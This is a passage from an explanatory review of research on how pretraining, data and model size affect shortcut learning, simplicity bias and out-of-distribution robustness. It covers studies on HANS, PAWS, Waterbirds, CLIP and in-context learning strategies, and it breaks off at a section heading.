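Experiments with language models had pointed in this direction several years earlier. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, then did the same with the Quora question pairs and PAWS. They included a copy of BERT-base with random starting parameters. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but ten times as much pretraining text. The results are averages of five runs:

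| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped a lot on HANS and hardly at all on PAWS, where every model did worse than guessing.

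Results from Tu and colleagues suggest that what most pretrained models learn about word order in pretraining is not enough for them to do well on HANS, and that they also need fine-tuning examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut. By their count, 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 examples have a premise that contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. They ranked all the non-entailment examples by word overlap and removed them from the top down. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored near chance on HANS, as poorly as models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others.

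But 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 examples, so this cut also removed many sentences with only partial overlap and made overlap a better predictor of entailment. In a second, more precise experiment, the researchers trained BERT-base on Quora and several related datasets, which raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Accuracy was 38.2% when they left out 228 Quora counterexamples (pairs with the same words but different meanings) and 44.3% when they left out 228 random Quora pairs. Most of the improvement therefore depended on fewer than one in a thousand of the Quora examples.

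Quora has 247 counterexamples of this kind, enough to have an effect but apparently too few for models to learn from well. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. The PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complicated grammar. The number of counterexamples a model needs seems to depend on how hard the core feature is for it.

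### Having a feature and preferring it

If pretraining works by making core features easier to use, more pretraining should reduce the number of counterexamples a model needs. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the released RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

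They then fine-tuned every model on sentences whose labels fit two rules. In one task, every positive example has a main verb ending in "-ing" and has "the" before "a", while negative examples have neither property. Each test sentence fits only one of the rules, so the model's answers show which rule it learned. The researchers paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, such as length and capitalization, to make 20 tasks. In some runs, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with counterexamples to the surface rule.

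| Pretraining text | Counterexamples needed to switch to the grammatical rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Switch incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Partway through the switch at 0% |

Only RoBERTa-base often followed the grammatical rule without any counterexamples, and even it followed the surface rule much of the time. The result also varied with the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples but strongly preferred a rule based on capitalization.

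Models with less pretraining could learn the grammatical features. When Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned them on data that fit only one rule, nearly all did almost perfectly, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. The main results leave out these failures. The researchers conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early and learn much later that these features matter.

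This could mean that pretraining changes the preference itself, as the first explanation holds. But one feature can take much more training to learn than another even when both allow nearly perfect accuracy, so the grammatical features may have continued to get easier after the models passed the test. The last step, from 1 billion to 30 billion words, also changed more than the amount of text, since RoBERTa-base had more varied text and was the largest model size the researchers considered.

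### How many bits it takes to learn a feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measure differences in ease that final accuracy can hide. They call a feature extractable if a model can learn to detect it accurately with little training, and they measure this as a description length. Imagine a sender and a receiver who have the same sentences and the same pretrained network. Only the sender knows which sentences have the feature:

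1. The sender transmits the labels for a first block of sentences.
2. Both train the network on these labels.
3. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next block, so labels that the network predicts confidently and correctly take few bits.
4. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels.

The total description length of the labels is small if the network learns the feature quickly. This connects the two meanings of simplicity, because a feature is easy if its labels have a short description when the sender and receiver both already have the pretrained network. Pretraining can shorten the description of a grammatical feature without changing the feature.

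The researchers first trained a small recurrent network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2, which took about 400 bits. When the core feature was whether it contained a 1 (290 bits), the network learned to use it even though only 0.1% of the training examples had the shortcut without the core feature. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched (about 398,000 bits), the network failed to learn to use it even with many such counterexamples.

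Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of core features and shortcuts. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples in the training data at which the model classified the test sentences almost perfectly. The easier the core feature was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained language model, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the core feature was easier than the shortcut, T5 used it even if the two coincided in every training example.

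These results may explain why Warstadt's models needed fewer counterexamples after more pretraining, but Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown extractability to be the cause. Their measure of extractability is also not fully independent of what it predicts, because they calculate it by training the same network to detect the same feature. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), extends the finding to models that learn from rewards instead of labeled examples.

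### Availability with and without pretraining

A more direct test compares the same architecture with and without pretraining. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, do this with a measure called availability. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table *K* with a row and a column for each training example. Each entry estimates how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. If a feature assigns the labels +1 and −1, listed in **g**, its availability is

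*A* = **g**ᵀ*K***g** / (‖**g**‖² ‖*K*‖),

where ‖**g**‖² is the sum of the squared labels and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Availability is high when training on an example mostly affects other examples with the same label, and the network then learns those labels quickly.

Suppose we have four images: a dark cat, a light cat, a dark dog and a light dog. The kernel value is 1 for an image with itself, 0.6 for two animals of the same color, 0.2 for two of the same species and 0 for two that share neither. The availability of color is then 0.59 and that of species is 0.25, so the network learns color first. If pretraining swapped the 0.6 and the 0.2, the two availabilities would also swap. The network would still learn the more available feature first, but that feature would now be species.

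In the experiment, 95% of the cats in the training set were dark, compared with 5% of the dogs. In a ResNet-18 with random starting parameters, the shortcut labels were more available than the true labels both early and late in training, and the network's test predictions depended more on the shortcut. In a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, the true labels were more available throughout, and the predictions depended more on them.

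This is the clearest example of pretraining changing which feature is easier, but it is a favorable one. ImageNet contains dogs and cats, so the pretrained network had already learned much of the task. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Lim and colleagues found that the shortcut labels remained more available even in a pretrained ResNet-18. Having the right kind of object in the pretraining set isn't always enough, since ImageNet includes many bird species too. (Ghosal's Waterbirds results suggest that a larger pretraining set might help.)

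The comparison also depends on relatively few images. Lim's shortcut labels are "cat" for dark-colored cats and "dog" for all other animals, so they differ from the true labels only for light-colored cats.

### When the bias lies in the fine-tuning data

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps a model deal with inputs unlike those in the fine-tuning data but does not correct a bias within that data. They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights. Suppose that the fine-tuning examples vary in some directions of the input space but not in others, and that some set of weights minimizes the loss. Gradient descent then ends at

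final weights = *w** + the part of the initial weights in the directions without variation,

where *w** depends only on the fine-tuning data. If all the photographs were taken in daylight, the initial weights, and therefore pretraining, can affect how the classifier handles pictures taken at night. But if both cats and dogs appear indoors and outdoors, with most of the cats indoors, the fine-tuning data alone determine how much the classifier relies on the setting.

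Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested pretrained vision transformers on altered versions of ImageNet. They measured effective robustness, which is out-of-distribution accuracy above what a model's ordinary test accuracy would predict. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness when the test images were upside down or had color tints that never appeared in training, but almost none when a tint predicted the class only in training.

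They also looked at 55 pretrained models on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original. None gained more than 1.8 percentage points of effective robustness, including a billion-parameter model pretrained on 2 billion captioned images.

On CelebA, a CLIP model fine-tuned on the full dataset had very little effective robustness. The researchers built a small dataset from photographs of women, pairing each with a copy edited only to switch the hair color to the other class. Fine-tuning the same model on 64 of these images gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though the dataset contained no men. Networks trained from scratch on such data needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. The 64 images removed the shortcut, and pretraining let the model apply what it learned from them to a much wider range of faces.

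This seems to conflict with the finding that larger pretrained models have better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The results differ partly because effective robustness leaves out any gain that usually comes with better average accuracy, so a pretrained model can do better on the worst group and still have an effective robustness of zero.

The theorem also assumes that the fine-tuning data determine how the classifier weighs every feature that varies, but a large network can often fit the same data in several ways. In Warstadt's tasks without counterexamples, no training sentence separates the two rules, so the test sentences require extrapolation and pretraining can affect which rule the model follows. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider Tu's result compatible with theirs because a model that generalizes from a few counterexamples is also extrapolating. This makes their rule of thumb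 hard to apply to datasets such as Waterbirds, where counterexamples exist but are rare.

### When pretraining supplies the shortcut

Pretraining can make shortcuts, as well as core features, easier to use. OLMo-2's pretraining text mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Larger countries generally appear more often (the correlation between log size and log mentions is 0.62), so choosing the more familiar name is a fairly good shortcut for comparing the sizes of countries.

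To find out whether these frequencies cause the shortcut, Chan and colleagues pretrained small models on text that mentioned each country about equally often. This made the early preference for common names much weaker. When they also balanced the comparison examples they added, the preference nearly disappeared and the models learned to compare the areas sooner. With the usual uneven frequencies, the preference faded during training but never disappeared. Even late in training, the models were more accurate when the correct answer was the more common name.

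## Separating the effect of parameters from the effect of data

Chan and colleagues weakened a shortcut by changing a model's pretraining text, and Lim and colleagues got the same ResNet-18 to rely on a different feature by pretraining it. Neither changed the number of parameters. This makes the evidence about size harder to interpret, because larger models have usually also been trained with more compute and on more, and more varied, data. They also score higher on most tests, so a better score on a shortcut test may only reflect general improvement.

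A model with more parameters can perform worse than a smaller one trained on more data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of Chinchilla and Gopher, two language models trained with the same amount of compute. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, with 280 billion, because it was trained on four times as much text.

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) point out in *open-sci-ref-0.02* that published language models also differ in architecture, data mixture, learning rate schedule and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of educational web pages, and it averaged 57% on 11 benchmarks. EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model of the same size, averaged 52% after training on 4 trillion tokens. Because EuroLLM-1.7B is weak for its size, comparing it with a larger model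 from the same developers could overstate the benefit of size.

Outsiders can't tell how much of an improvement in the leading closed models came from size, because their developers seldom publish parameter counts.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Effective robustness addresses one of these problems, which is that models with higher accuracy on ordinary tests also tend to do better out of distribution. It measures how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds what is usual for models with the same ordinary accuracy. Suppose models that score 80% on an ordinary test usually score 60% out of distribution. A model that scores 80% and 68% then has 8 points of effective robustness. If models that score 85% usually score 65% out of distribution, a larger model with those scores has no effective robustness, even though it does 5 points better out of distribution than a typical model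 at 80%.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write this as

ρ(*f*) = out-of-distribution accuracy of *f* − β(ordinary accuracy of *f*),

where β is a curve fitted to a group of baseline models. According to *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), the measure is useful for studying data because it removes differences that come from training settings or the number of training examples.

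Effective robustness can mislead, though, because a model can gain it by getting worse. Suppose the curve predicts that accuracy on shifted data is always 20 points below ordinary accuracy, and someone replaces half of a typical model's answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes. Its ordinary accuracy falls from 80% to about 40%, and its accuracy on shifted data falls from 60% to about 30%, which is 10 points above the curve. Fang and colleagues found that some ways of wording CLIP's prompts seemed to help only because of this effect.

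### What made CLIP robust

CLIP was the first widely known model with high effective robustness on natural changes to ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy, while CLIP loses 6. But CLIP differs from those classifiers in several ways at once, including its 400 million training images, their captions and its training objective.

To test whether captions explained CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained a CLIP model on the images and text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Both models had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of the original CLIP.

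Fang and colleagues then took 15 million captioned Flickr images that do make CLIP models more robust, and trained a network that hardly used the captions. It learned first from the images alone, then from class labels found by searching the captions for class names. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the out-of-distribution tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same images. To rule out the number of images as the cause of the robustness, they relied on earlier findings that discarding training images at random lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the kinds of images in its training data.

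Later work suggests that part of this robustness comes from the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined about 200 million images from LAION, a web dataset used to train CLIP models. At least 7.9% were drawings, paintings or other renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. A CLIP model trained only on 57 million natural images did much worse on renditions. Sketches are out-of-distribution for an ImageNet classifier but not for a model trained on millions of them, so CLIP could do well on sketches without any change in its preference for easy features.

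*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that the source of the training data also affects which changes a CLIP model can handle, such as changes in texture or shape. A single robustness score can hide these differences.

### How much pretraining data it takes

Fang and colleagues ruled out the amount of data as the cause, but Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues found in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) that it mattered most. They pretrained image networks on different datasets, then fine-tuned them to identify 182 animal species in iWildCam, a set of about 130,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The out-of-distribution test uses photographs from new cameras, so backgrounds that went with certain animals in training may no longer help identify them.

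Effective robustness fell as the researchers reduced the number of pretraining images. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, still made the networks clearly more robust than training from scratch. With 5,000, they were about as robust as networks trained from scratch.

The variety of the images mattered surprisingly little when their number stayed the same:

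- With 60,000 images in total, having four times as many classes worked no better than having four times as many images per class.
- Drawing each broad class from 4 narrower ones instead of 12 made no difference.
- Pretraining on ImageNet's 600 classes of objects gave about the same effective robustness as pretraining on its 400 classes of animals, although the final task includes only animals.
- Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 5 reduced the benefit but did not remove it.
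- Computer-generated fractals helped much less than photographs. But 150,000 realistic images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, worked as well as the same number of real ones.

When Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained networks as different as AlexNet and ResNet on the same images, the networks' scores on the two tests all fell near one curve. Better networks scored higher on both tests but had about the same effective robustness.

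More data also helps only up to a point. CLIP models pretrained on 400 million images fell on the same curve as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. On some other tasks, pretraining gave no effective robustness.

The disagreement with Fang and colleagues probably arises because the researchers removed different data. The earlier studies removed examples of the task, which lowers ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy together. Ramanujan and colleagues kept the task's examples and removed pretraining images, which can provide features that models do not learn well from the task's own data.

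Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, trained networks from scratch on different amounts of data. Their task has 100 ImageNet classes, and they averaged accuracy over four out-of-distribution versions of ImageNet. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Average out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
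| About 120,000 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| 2 times as many | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| 4 times | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| 10 times | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| 20 times | 92.7% | 70.2% |

Between the second and fourth rows, ordinary accuracy barely changed while out-of-distribution accuracy rose by 14 points, so general improvement can't explain the gain. But the added images came from other collections, so the variety of the data increased along with the amount. With 2.4 million images, the network was about as robust as a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder trained on 400 million images.

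Feuer and colleagues also varied the number of parameters while keeping the data fixed. Larger ResNets were more robust, but the benefit was small when data were limited, and a larger network could do worse with 120,000 images or fewer. But size seemed very important among more than 650 public models. Only 86 of them had over 100 million parameters, yet 54 of the 100 most robust models were in this group. The public models also differ in training data and design, so the controlled ResNet comparison is better evidence about the effect of parameters.

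Architecture also mattered. A small vision transformer with 88% as many parameters as ResNet-50 averaged only 25.6% accuracy out of distribution when trained on the smallest dataset. Some of the gap between it and ResNet-50 reflects its lower ordinary accuracy of 71.3%.

### Language models with the same loss

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. It compared the loss of more than 6,000 checkpoints (versions of models saved during training) on general text with their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Checkpoints trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve whatever the model's size, but changing the pretraining data moved the curve. Architecture made little difference, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which works quite differently.

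For example, two Llama models with 417 million parameters had the same average loss on general text, 3.58. On benchmark answers, the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had a loss of 4.04, compared with 4.78 for the one trained on C4, a broader web dataset. Most of this difference came from one benchmark, the MMLU exam questions.

This suggests size helps on ordinary benchmarks mainly by lowering the loss on general text. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, which these benchmarks were not built to detect. The models the researchers trained themselves were also small. Huang and colleagues found that larger models did better on very rare tasks than smaller models with the same loss on ordinary text.

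### Changing the training mixture to reduce simplicity bias

If data matter this much, we should be able to reduce simplicity bias without changing the model's size. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*. They define simplicity bias as the tendency to learn simpler features earlier in training, which is close to the preference for easy features.

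The analysis began with a simplified transformer that learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Entropy measured how evenly training time was divided among the features, with higher entropy meaning less simplicity bias. For two features, the entropy is 0.47 bits if one takes 10% of the time and the other 90%, and 0.88 bits if they take 30% and 70%.

Gangavarapu and colleagues proved that sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that seeks flat solutions, gives higher entropy early in training than ordinary gradient descent. It slows the learning of every feature, but of easy ones relatively more. Wilson associates flat solutions with short descriptions, so the method might favor simple functions, yet here it weakens the preference for easy features.

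The method is expensive, and a version for language models took about six times as long as standard training. The researchers therefore looked for a similar effect from the data:

1. They trained a small model, Pythia-70M, on a third of a pass through 262,000 math problems and recorded its loss on every problem at five points.
2. They used these losses to divide the problems into an easy group and a hard group, which contained about 38% of the problems.
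3. They fine-tuned larger models on a mixture in which the hard problems appeared more often.

Average accuracy on math tests improved for all four models, which had 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest relative gain was 18%, which would raise a score of 50% to 59%. Extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because repeating random problems the same number of times didn't help and repeating easy ones made the results worse.

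It is less certain that the better math scores reflect lower simplicity bias. Gangavarapu and colleagues observed that the simplified transformer learned more evenly, but in the language models they measured only accuracy, not which features the models used. Hard problems might help for other reasons, such as teaching longer solutions. They also changed only the fine-tuning data, so we can't tell from this result what a different pretraining mixture would do.

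*Escaping the SpuriVerse* provides more direct evidence about shortcuts. The two models it fine-tuned became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of shortcut when the fine-tuning data included more kinds.

### A grid of sizes and data amounts

To separate parameters from data, researchers need to train several sizes of model on several amounts of data, in every combination. Ghosal's Waterbirds results already contain a small grid of this kind. These are the worst-group accuracies of two vision transformers after pretraining on two datasets:

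| Parameters | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |

The gain from the top left cell to the bottom right cell is 47.5 points, but both the network and the dataset grow between them. Comparing only these cells might lead someone to credit the whole gain to network size. Starting from the top left cell, enlarging only the network adds 2.8 points, while enlarging only the dataset adds 29.9. The remaining 14.8 points appear only when both increase, so they can't be credited to either factor alone. The two datasets also differ in variety, so even the 29.9 points are not purely an effect of the amount of data.

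A better version for language models might train a separate model for each combination of four sizes (100 million, 400 million, 1.6 billion and 6.4 billion parameters) and four amounts of data (10, 40, 160 and 640 billion tokens). All 16 models would train on text in the same order, with each smaller dataset forming the beginning of the next larger one. A second set of runs on less varied text could separate the effect of the data's variety from the effect of its amount.

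Researchers would also have to tune the learning rate, the size of each training step, for every combination. Otherwise a larger model could look better only because the smaller one was badly tuned. The learning rate can also distort comparisons of memorization. Checkpoints from the middle of a long run aren't a perfect substitute for short runs, because developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end. Nezhurina and colleagues kept it constant for most of training and lowered it over the last 20%. With this schedule, researchers could copy the model at 10, 40 and 160 billion tokens, then finish training each copy separately while lowering its learning rate.

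Test accuracy is harder to match because a larger model trained on the same data is usually more accurate. With the data fixed, researchers could first fine-tune every model on the same task and measure the full effect of size on worst-group accuracy. They could then fit one curve of worst-group accuracy against overall test accuracy and check whether larger models lie above it. If larger models do better in the first comparison but stay on the curve in the second, size reduces errors from shortcuts only as much as a general improvement in accuracy would.

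The experiment would require a manageable amount of compute. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations for *N* parameters and *D* tokens, which comes to 4.3 × 10²² for all 16 runs, or 1.3 × 10²³ with three random seeds each. By the same formula, training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, took 1.1 × 10²³. Tuning would add to the total. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a way to conduct several pretraining experiments within one run and check whether they interfere with each other, tested on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Researchers could use it to plant several shortcuts in the same text.

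### Open models that come close

Pythia meets the requirement for data order, since every model size is trained on the same text in the same sequence. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), the dataset has 300 billion tokens and each training step uses 2 million. After 10,000 steps, a Pythia model of any size has been trained on the same 20 billion tokens. A related family, PolyPythias, adds repeated runs with different random seeds. But the type of data varies little across Pythia models, and the only models trained on less data are checkpoints from longer runs.

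*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) offers much more variety, with 1,050 models covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, although most of the repeated runs stopped early. The repetition matters because the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was as much as 2 points for some datasets, even at the largest size. But every full run uses 100 tokens per parameter, so a model ten times larger also gets ten times more data.

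The open-sci-ref models of Nezhurina and colleagues come closest to the full grid. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on each of nine datasets for 300 billion tokens. Only the largest models also had runs of a trillion tokens, and the researchers tuned the training procedure at 1.3 billion parameters and used it unchanged at the other sizes. The whole grid is necessary because comparing datasets at one model size can be misleading. Models trained on the MixtureVitae dataset, for example, ranked near the bottom at the smallest size but in the middle at the largest.

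DataDecide and open-sci-ref report results on ordinary benchmarks, not shortcut tests, but other researchers could fine-tune the released models on MultiNLI and test them on HANS. The bigger limitation is the size of the models. In Chan's experiments, only the OLMo-2 models with at least 13 billion parameters stopped relying on the position shortcut, so the released models and the proposed 16-run grid would both miss this change. Adding models with 25.6 billion parameters to the grid would cover it, at about four times the compute.

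## Whether extra width raises or lowers the penalty on complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement of how size affects the preference for short descriptions. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, they trained small transformers of different widths on the same artificial data and estimated that the wider ones penalized complexity less. Huh and colleagues claim instead that the bias toward simple fits grows with size.

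Wurgaft's experiments concern in-context learning, in which a network adapts its predictions to the examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. A network can do this in different ways, some of which take much longer to describe than others.

### Two ways to predict the next ball

In the simplest of three settings, a transformer reads a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. Each urn has its own random mix of types, and all the training sequences come from a fixed set of *D* urns. Wurgaft and colleagues compare the network with two ideal predictors:

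- The memorizing predictor stores the mix in every training urn. It calculates how likely each urn is to have produced the sequence so far, then averages the stored mixes using these probabilities as weights.
- The generalizing predictor stores no urns. It counts the balls of each type in the sequence, adds one to each count and turns the counts into proportions.

Suppose urns hold red and blue balls, and there are two training urns, one 90% red and the other 50% red. After three red balls and one blue, the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 72% and the generalizing predictor gives it 67%. The memorizing predictor does better on the training urns because it has stored their proportions. But if a new urn is 20% red, the memorizing predictor settles on 50%, the closest proportion it has stored, while the generalizing predictor approaches 20% as more balls are drawn.

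The other two settings are linear regression and a classification task, each with its own versions of the two predictors. In all three settings, networks trained on few tasks came to behave like the memorizing predictor, and networks trained on many tasks came to behave like the generalizing one. With a moderate number of tasks, networks generalized first and later switched to memorizing, a pattern known as transient generalization.

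This is puzzling if training only lowers the loss, because memorizing gives a lower training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it by a preference for simple solutions. The memorizing predictor needs a table that grows with every task, which makes it more complex than the short rule the generalizing predictor uses.

### The log-odds formula

They treat training as if it were a Bayesian choice between the two predictors, *M* for memorizing and *G* for generalizing. The formula gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of *M* divided by the probability of *G*:

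1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after training are the log-odds before training plus the logarithm of how much more probable the training data are under *M* than under *G*.
2. Before training, a predictor with description length *K* has a probability proportional to 2^(−*K*^β). If β is 1, every additional bit halves the probability. If β is smaller, long descriptions cost less.
3. Each training sequence favors *M* by Δ*L*(*D*), the average loss of *G* minus the average loss of *M*.
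4. Networks learn less and less from each further step of training. If the loss approaches its floor as a power law with exponent α, then *N* steps are worth only γ*N*^(1−α) steps of an ideal Bayesian learner, where γ is a constant.

Together these give

η(*N*, *D*) = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L*(*D*) − Δ*K*(*D*)^β,

where Δ*K*(*D*)^β is shorthand for ln 2 × (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β). The first term is the evidence that memorizing fits the data better, and the second is the price of its greater complexity. The network should behave like a weighted average of the two predictors, with a weight of 1/(1 + *e*^(−η)) on memorizing.

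Early in training, *N* is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. Evidence builds up until the two terms are equal, and then the network switches to memorizing. Adding tasks delays the switch because it makes the table longer. It can also make the two predictors more alike, which reduces Δ*L*.

### Estimating complexity with file compressors

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's description length by writing the predictor as a Python program. They removed the comments, added any stored data such as the table of urns, and compressed the result with four standard programs (lzma, bzip2, brotli and zstd). They used the size of the smallest compressed file as the estimate of *K*.

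The researchers chose the remaining values, α, β and γ, to bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the transformer's. They used 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks for fitting and kept the rest for testing. Each fit covered 11 training runs, and they repeated the procedure for 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and task dimension.

The formula predicted the networks' behavior well without using their weights. In linear regression it explained an average of 97% of the variation in their predictions, and in classification it matched them 92% of the time. The calculated probability of memorizing correlated at 0.98 or higher with a measure of how close each network was to the memorizing predictor. When the researchers fixed β at 1, the penalty was much too steep.

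Three of the classification conditions were an exception. The compressed files for the two predictors were about the same size, yet networks with few items to learn showed a clear bias toward memorizing them. Wurgaft and colleagues got a good fit in these conditions only by multiplying the size of the generalizing program by five. The size of a compressed Python file is evidently not always a good guide to what is simple for a transformer.

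### What happened when the networks got wider

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which gathers information from other positions in the sequence, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes that information. Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the MLP, mainly between 32 and 512 units. Wider networks memorized more, and kept memorizing at task counts where narrower ones generalized. In the fitted formula, β fell exponentially with width.

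A small change in β can greatly change how soon the network starts to memorize. In an invented example, the memorizing program compresses to 20,000 bits and the generalizing one to 4,000. The complexity term is then about 54 when β is 0.5 and about 17 when β is 0.4. If α is 0.5, the training time before the switch is proportional to the square of this term, so with the lower β the network starts to memorize after about a tenth as many steps.

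In this setting, the weaker penalty does harm because the simple solution is the one that works on new tasks, and a wider network loses the ability to solve them sooner. A weaker penalty often helps when the simple solution is a shortcut that fails.

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest only as a possibility that "larger models penalize complexity less". They introduced β to account for how hard it is for a transformer to implement a program, and they call this simple link between file size and difficulty of implementation a crucial limitation. A wide MLP has more room for a table of urns. If that makes the table easier to learn, the fitted β will fall even if the network's bias toward whatever is easy for it to learn stays the same.

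The fit could also fail to distinguish β from γ. The switch happens where the two terms are equal, so a lower β or a higher γ would make it happen earlier. Only the sharpness of the switch and how its timing changes with the number of tasks can separate them.

### Preference, speed or capacity

Other studies explain the same switch from memorization to generalization without a preference for simplicity. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied a small transformer in which largely independent parts of the network memorize and generalize. They found that the switch results from the relative speed at which these parts learn, not from limited capacity. If so, width could matter only because it speeds up the part that memorizes.

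Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) later found evidence that capacity matters too. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, they trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends on the one before. They describe two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower one, the network memorizes without first learning the best general rule. Between the two, it learns that rule and later gives it up for memorizing. The lower threshold comes from a race between parts of the network, as in the earlier study.

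When the number of chains exceeds the higher threshold, the network seems to generalize permanently, because it can't reliably store and retrieve them. As the number approaches this threshold, the time spent generalizing grows roughly as the inverse square of the remaining distance, so halving the distance makes that time about four times as long.

Training for longer can help distinguish a preference for simplicity from a capacity limit. In Wurgaft's formula, enough training always overcomes the complexity penalty if memorizing has a lower loss, but it can't make up for insufficient capacity. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on many tasks continued to drift toward memorizing. But they usually stopped training after 100,000 steps, so the drift doesn't establish that these networks would ever have fully switched to memorizing.

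It also matters which part of the network gets wider. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports that increasing the embedding dimension (the number of values representing each position), with proportionally more attention heads, had no discernible effect on the number of tasks at which transformers begin to generalize. More weight decay consistently lowered that threshold. This partly supports Huh and colleagues, who name weight decay as one possible source of simplicity bias, but it ties the bias to a training setting rather than to size. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) found slightly lower thresholds in smaller networks, in the same direction as Wurgaft's result.

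Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues found that width in their regression networks changed how many features would fit, but not which were worth learning first. Someone who saw only that the wider network had learned the more complex tasks could easily and wrongly conclude that it penalized complexity less.

### Choosing the simplest explanation of a prompt

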